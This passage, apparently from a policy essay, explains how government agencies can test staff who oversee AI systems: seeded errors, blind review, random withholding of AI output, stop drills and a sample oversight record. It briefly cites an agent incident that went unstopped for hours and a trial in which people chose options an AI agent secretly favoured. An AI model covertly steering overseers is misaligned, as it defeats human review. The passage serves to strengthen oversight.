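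Review reduces the number of errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means more than half of the overrides have to be right. The detection rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate when 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and more than 99 times when 1 per cent are wrong.

An agency should therefore test its reviewers again whenever the supplier improves the model. If the improved model gets only 1 per cent of outputs wrong and the morning team reviews them as before, errors will rise from 100 to 159.

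The formula changes slightly when officials have to supply an amount, because they may catch a wrong figure but replace it with another wrong one. If they correct a share *r* of the errors they catch, the remaining error rate is *e*(1 − *dr*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. With an *r* of 80 per cent, the morning team would leave 435 errors instead of 395.

### Seeded cases

To use the formula, an agency has to know which outputs are wrong, and one way to know is to plant errors. The US Transportation Security Administration adds fake images of weapons to airport screeners' live X-ray feeds, and American clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents the testers know but the laboratory doesn't. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites these as precedents for testing the staff who review AI agents inside the companies that build them.

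A benefits office could start with a closed claim that two experienced officials agree should be paid. A tester changes the name and personal details, writes a fake AI recommendation to refuse the claim that doesn't account for a doctor's letter on page 41, and puts the claim in an official's ordinary queue. The software prevents the claim from triggering any letter or payment. If the official approves the refusal, the tester records a miss.

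The test also needs cases in which the AI is right. Gan and Gan (2026) point out in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that without them, a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to catch every error. They add that the planted errors should be the types the agency has said its reviewers must catch. If an office plants only misspelled names, it won't learn whether its reviewers notice missing letters.

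The number of errors the tester plants also matters, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) varied how often the target appeared and found that people missed it less often, but raised more false alarms, when it was more common. If half the cases in a test contain an error, officials will probably catch a larger share of errors than they do in ordinary work, where perhaps one output in 20 is wrong. Adding 100 planted errors to 10,000 real cases avoids most of this problem, because it raises the share of wrong outputs only from 5 to about 6 per cent.

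The same study found that adding reviewers can increase the miss rate. In one experiment, a tenth of the cases contained the target, and individuals missed more than half of those cases. Pooling the judgements of more people made the miss rate worse, because a majority vote misses whatever most of the voters overlook.

Small tests give imprecise results. If officials catch 45 of 50 seeded errors, their detection rate in the test is 90 per cent, but their true rate could plausibly be from about 79 to 96 per cent (a 95 per cent confidence interval). If they catch 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 85 to 93 per cent. An agency that promised to catch 85 per cent of errors therefore couldn't be confident that it had done so after testing only 50 cases. It should also spread the cases among its staff, because it can't infer much about its other officials from 50 cases reviewed by one diligent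 person.

Measuring false overrides requires even larger samples. If officials wrongly change 1 per cent of correct outputs, a test with 100 correct outputs will contain one false override on average, but could easily contain none or three.

### Blind review

Seeded cases test only for errors that someone thought to plant. Blind review can reveal other errors, because a second official decides a real case without seeing the AI's output or the first official's decision.

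Suppose the agency wants to evaluate the morning team but doesn't know how many of the AI's outputs were wrong. According to the log, the team overrode 295 outputs and accepted 9,705. Blind reviewers decide all 295 overridden cases afresh and conclude that the team was right to override 200 and wrong to override 95. They also decide a random sample of 400 accepted cases and find that the AI was wrong in 12, or 3 per cent. If the AI was wrong in the same share of all 9,705 accepted cases, the team missed about 291 errors. The team therefore caught 200 of about 491 errors, a detection rate of about 41 per cent.

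Most of the uncertainty comes from those 12 cases. With a sample of 400, the true share of wrong acceptances could be from about 1.7 to 5.2 per cent, which puts the detection rate between roughly 30 and 55 per cent. Even so, this range is far more informative than the override rate. The agency can be fairly sure that the morning team misses a large share of the AI's errors but removes more errors than it creates.

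The team was right in about two-thirds of its overrides, but checking the overrides alone would be misleading because that leaves out the errors the team accepted.

Blind reviewers also make mistakes, so when one disagrees with the original decision, a third person can settle the case. That person reads the file and both sets of reasons without being told which decision came from the office. The agency should also give some cases to two blind reviewers and publish how often they agree. If they agree on only 90 per cent of those cases, an apparent error rate of 5 per cent could be mostly reasonable differences of opinion.

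### Withholding the AI's output at random

Seeded cases and blind review measure how well officials correct the AI. To learn whether officials decide better with the AI than without it, an agency can hide the AI's output in randomly chosen cases.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues did this in live bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, for their paper *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). At these hearings, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on a promise to return or to require a cash deposit. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that the defendant will miss court or commit a crime, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The researchers showed the judge the recommendation in about half of roughly 1,900 cases, chosen at random, and compared the results with those from the other cases.

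The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendations in 30.1 per cent of cases when the recommendation was hidden and in 24.5 per cent when it was shown. Showing the recommendation therefore changed roughly one decision in 18. This effect can't be calculated from the override rate alone, because the judge would have made most of the matching decisions without seeing the recommendation.

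The recommendation did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Following it in every case would have made them worse, largely by imposing cash bail on more people who didn't need it. In this court, the judge's freedom to disagree with the recommendation spared some defendants unnecessary cash bail.

Random withholding also helps with the selective labels problem, which arises here because nobody sees how defendants who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. Suppose 80 of every 100 defendants would return to court if released on a promise. The judge releases 60 of those 80 when the recommendation is hidden and 65 when it is visible, and so imposes needless bail on 20 people in the first group and 15 in the second. Researchers wouldn't know the figure of 80, but random selection makes it about the same in both groups, so they can still calculate the difference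 of five.

This method suits government because a human makes every decision, as the law often requires. But an official who sees the AI's output in half of all cases may learn its patterns and apply them to the rest, which would make the AI's influence look smaller than it is.

Hiding the AI's output from officials can also show whether they are losing their skills. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for growths that can become cancerous. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, doctors found such a growth in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4 per cent before. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could explain some of the fall.

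In another simulation, organisations adjusted how much their staff practised to the quality of their automated checker. With a very good checker, the organisation caught 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker worked but only 21.5 per cent when it first failed, because staff had stopped practising. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8 and 75.0 per cent. These figures come from a model, not a real office, but they show why an agency should test its staff both with and without the AI.

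Some industries already require practice. In the US, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for people who check AI, with a minimum amount of unaided work, a regular test and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum.

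### From fewer errors to less harm

An office can reduce its errors without helping people much, because some errors matter far more than others. Suppose 400 of the AI's 500 errors delay a payment by a day and the other 100 refuse a payment. If officials catch 200 of the delays and none of the refusals, their detection rate is 40 per cent, but every wrongly refused claimant still goes without money. The agency should therefore report the detection rate for serious errors separately, and plant enough serious errors to measure it.

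Review can also harm people by delaying decisions. If it adds three weeks to every claim, thousands of people with correct outputs wait longer so that officials can help a few hundred. To judge whether the delay is worthwhile, an agency needs to follow a random sample of claimants and record how much money they wrongly lost, for how long, and how long they waited for a decision. It can then compare different types of review, provided it assigned claims to them at random. If officials gave the hardest claims the most careful review, those claims might still contain the most errors, and careful review would look harmful.

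### Stop drills

People who monitor a live system also need to be able to stop it quickly. Pistillo and colleagues divide the response into three delays: from the fault to the alert, from the alert to the start of human review, and from then until the problem is under control. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, automatic monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody shut the agent down for another two and a half hours. Faster alerts would have made little difference, because most of the delay came after the review began.

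A benefits office can measure the same delays with a drill. A tester sets up a copy of the letter-writing system to produce faulty letters, without warning the staff on duty, and times each stage. At 20 letters a minute, a delay of two and a half hours would result in 3,000 faulty letters. The office should hold some drills when the usual manager is away, to check that someone else has permission to press the stop button.

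The drill should also test how the team handles many alerts arriving at once. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that a team able to review about 50 cases a week would take years to work through 5,000 alerts (about 100 weeks). A government team that copes well with one alert at a time could also be overwhelmed if a serious fault triggered many together.

### Testing people who use assistants

Testers can also plant errors in AI-written summaries, even though a summary gives officials no yes-or-no output to override. The tester alters a file's summary by changing a date, turning "can't work" into "can work", adding a claim that isn't in the file or leaving out a doctor's letter. The official receives the altered summary and has access to the whole file, as in normal work. The tester records whether the official corrects the summary and whether the error affects the decision.

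The agency should publish a separate result for each type of error. Suppose officials catch 24 of 30 false statements but only 6 of 30 omissions. The average detection rate is 50 per cent, which hides that they miss four in five omissions. Displaying a list of every document in the file beside the summary might solve that problem, but longer training on checking statements wouldn't.

To check finished work, a second official first reads the source and lists the facts that matter to the decision. The official then reads the summary and marks each fact as correct, wrong or missing. The order matters because someone who reads the summary first may look in the source only for what the summary contains. For a public consultation, the official would read a random sample of responses and check whether each one's main point appears under the right theme.

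Random withholding works here as well. Some officials decide a set of files with summaries and others decide the same files without them. If the officials with summaries are faster but miss more of the decisive letters, the agency can weigh the time saved against the additional letters missed.

### Testing people who oversee agents

To test oversight of an agent, the tester plants flaws in its plans and actions. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its outputs alone. In the earlier example of Anna Brown's change of address, the tester could give the official a plan that selects the wrong Anna Brown and see whether the official notices the different date of birth. In another test, the plan would be correct but the action that followed would depart from it.

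People may find it hard to tell good proposals from persuasive ones. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option their AI agent secretly favoured. They suggest measuring how often people with the final say reject deliberately flawed proposals.

If an automatic monitor checks the agent before staff do, the agency should measure the monitor and staff together. Suppose a tester plants 100 flaws, the monitor flags 80, and staff stop 60 of those. Staff have caught 75 per cent of the flaws they saw, but the agency has caught only 60 per cent of the total. Reporting only the staff's rate would leave out the 20 flaws the monitor missed.

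The agency also needs to know which actions require approval. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for companies that use AI in their own research, including a list of what AI systems may do with and without human approval. The agency could make a similar list, mark actions as consequential if they have serious effects or are hard to undo, and use its logs to calculate the share of consequential actions that a person approved before they took effect. If an agent took 10,000 actions, of which 200 were consequential, and a person approved 150 of those 200 in advance, the agency would publish a figure of 75 per cent. Dividing by all 10,000 actions would mix changes to someone's housing support with routine database searches.

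Approval doesn't prove that the action was right, so Chan and colleagues also suggest comparing how many defects turn up later in work that received different levels of review. They rate this as one of the most demanding metrics to collect, because the organisation has to tag each output with the review it received and trace later defects back to that output.

To test whether staff can undo an agent's work, a tester lets the agent make a wrong change in copies of all the databases it can reach and asks staff to restore them. The tester then looks for anything they missed, such as a payment calculated from the wrong address. Kasneci and Kasneci propose counting the irreversible actions that follow from each AI error. This count would help an office decide where to add approvals, since it needs less protection against a mistake that staff can reverse in a minute than against one that causes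 a letter to be sent.

Testing can also help an agency choose a system. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76 per cent, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. The first would need about a third more staff time for review, which a buyer who looked only at accuracy would miss.

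### Objections to testing

Testing takes a lot of staff time, though perhaps less than people expect. In the blind review of the morning team, officials decided 695 cases again. At ten minutes each, that is about 116 hours, or roughly three weeks' work for one person. Reviewing the original 10,000 cases at the same speed would take 1,667 hours, so the test would add about 7 per cent to the review time. A department with many small systems couldn't do this for each one, and wouldn't need to. It could use a checklist for a tool that tidies up meeting notes and keep full tests for systems that can deny people money, care or liberty. It should repeat those tests after a major change to the model, the caseload or the staff.

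A more fundamental objection is that many government decisions have no agreed right answer. Two sensible officials may disagree about whether to cancel someone's benefit. Langer and colleagues raise the same problem for fairness, which has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once. An agency can deal with part of this by having several blind reviewers judge each case and treating their answer as a reasonable standard when they agree. If they disagree, the agency shouldn't score either answer as an error, but it can still check whether the official considered the relevant facts and gave a reason. No test can settle which definition of fairness is right, so the agency has to choose one and publish it before the test. Critics can then dispute the choice openly.

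Officials and managers may also game the tests. Officials could learn to recognise the seeded cases, and managers could plant errors that are easy to catch. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, so the results probably overstate ordinary performance. An outside auditor could write the cases, change them regularly and keep them secret from managers. Publishing the false override rate (how often officials reject correct AI outputs) as well would expose managers who tell officials to object to everything.

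Seeding false cases into live work could hurt real people. A fictitious refusal might reach a real address, and each seeded case takes staff time away from real claims. The software must stop seeded cases before they affect payments, letters or official statistics, and a named person must remove them afterwards. If an office can't guarantee this, it should use a separate practice queue, even though staff will know they are taking a test. The agency should also tell staff that it uses seeded cases and what it will do with the results. If it punishes staff for each miss, they may protect themselves by rejecting too many correct outputs.

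Finally, keeping records of work can change the work itself. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. Fifty-eight said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those considered the changes positive. Some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One reported people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets and reversing them after the audit.

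Chappidi and colleagues call this broader effect accountability capture, in which an organisation reshapes its work to produce the records somebody asked for. Their respondents volunteered through an online platform and worked in many industries, so the survey can't show how common evasion is in government, but its findings fit what happened in Poland, where some counsellors adjusted the answers to avoid recording an override.

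Agencies should be careful about which records they demand. If officials must keep each file open for five minutes, some will leave it open without reading it. An agency can reduce this problem by collecting times and clicks automatically, using them to find overloaded teams rather than to rank individuals, and relying on blind review for its main results, since the right decision on a case is harder to fake than the time spent on it.

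### A record that fits on one page

An agency could publish its answers to the six questions on a single page. Gaube and colleagues' template is a useful starting point for the descriptive part. It covers the task, the AI's known weaknesses, the overseers' skills and authority, the signals they receive and the ways they can intervene. When Gaube and colleagues tried it in four fields, they found that detailed answers required people who knew the daily work as well as people who knew the technology and the rules. The record below is much shorter and adds test results. Its council, system and figures are invented.

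| Northmere Council: Housing Support Adviser | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| What the AI does | Reads each claim and recommends paying or refusing it |
| Type of oversight | An official approves every decision before it takes effect |
| Who reviews, and what they see | Four trained benefits officers, who see the recommendation and the full file |
| Power | Officers can reverse any recommendation without a supervisor's consent; they give a short reason whether they agree or disagree |
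| Time | 24 claims a day each, or at most 20 minutes per claim; the median was 11 minutes |
| Enforcement | In 30 attempts, a tester failed to issue a decision without approval, but could approve a claim without opening the file; the council fixed this in March |
| Use | 394 overrides in 12,000 claims (3.3 per cent) |
| Seeded errors caught | 42 of 60, or 70 per cent (likely range 57 to 80): 27 of 30 wrong income figures and 15 of 30 overlooked documents |
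| Blind review | Of the 394 overrides, 336 were right and 58 wrong; of 600 accepted recommendations, 7 were wrong |
| Estimated effect on errors | About 470 before review and 190 after (likely range after review 120 to 340) |
| Effect on harm | Not yet known; from January 2027 the council will hide the recommendation in one claim in ten and compare the results |
| Stopping and undoing | In a drill in May, staff stopped faulty letters after 22 minutes; 40 test letters had already gone to the print queue, and staff cancelled 31 |
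| How to object | Ask for a new decision by an officer who hasn't seen the AI's recommendation |
| Who ran the tests, and when they will repeat them | The county auditor; every year and after any change to the model |
| Published limit | Officers should catch at least 80 per cent of seeded errors of each type |

A reader can check the main estimate from the counts. Seven wrong acceptances in 600 is about 1.2 per cent, which suggests about 135 errors among the 11,606 recommendations that officers accepted. Officers also corrected 336 errors, so there were about 470 before review. About 190 remained afterwards, made up of the 135 that officers missed and the 58 they introduced by changing correct recommendations to wrong ones.

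Northmere's oversight is functional, but its officers catch only half of the overlooked documents, which fails the council's limit. The council would have learned from an average of 70 per cent that its officers needed to improve, but not that they needed help finding documents. It could now show officers a list of every document the AI didn't use, and repeat the test to see whether they catch more.
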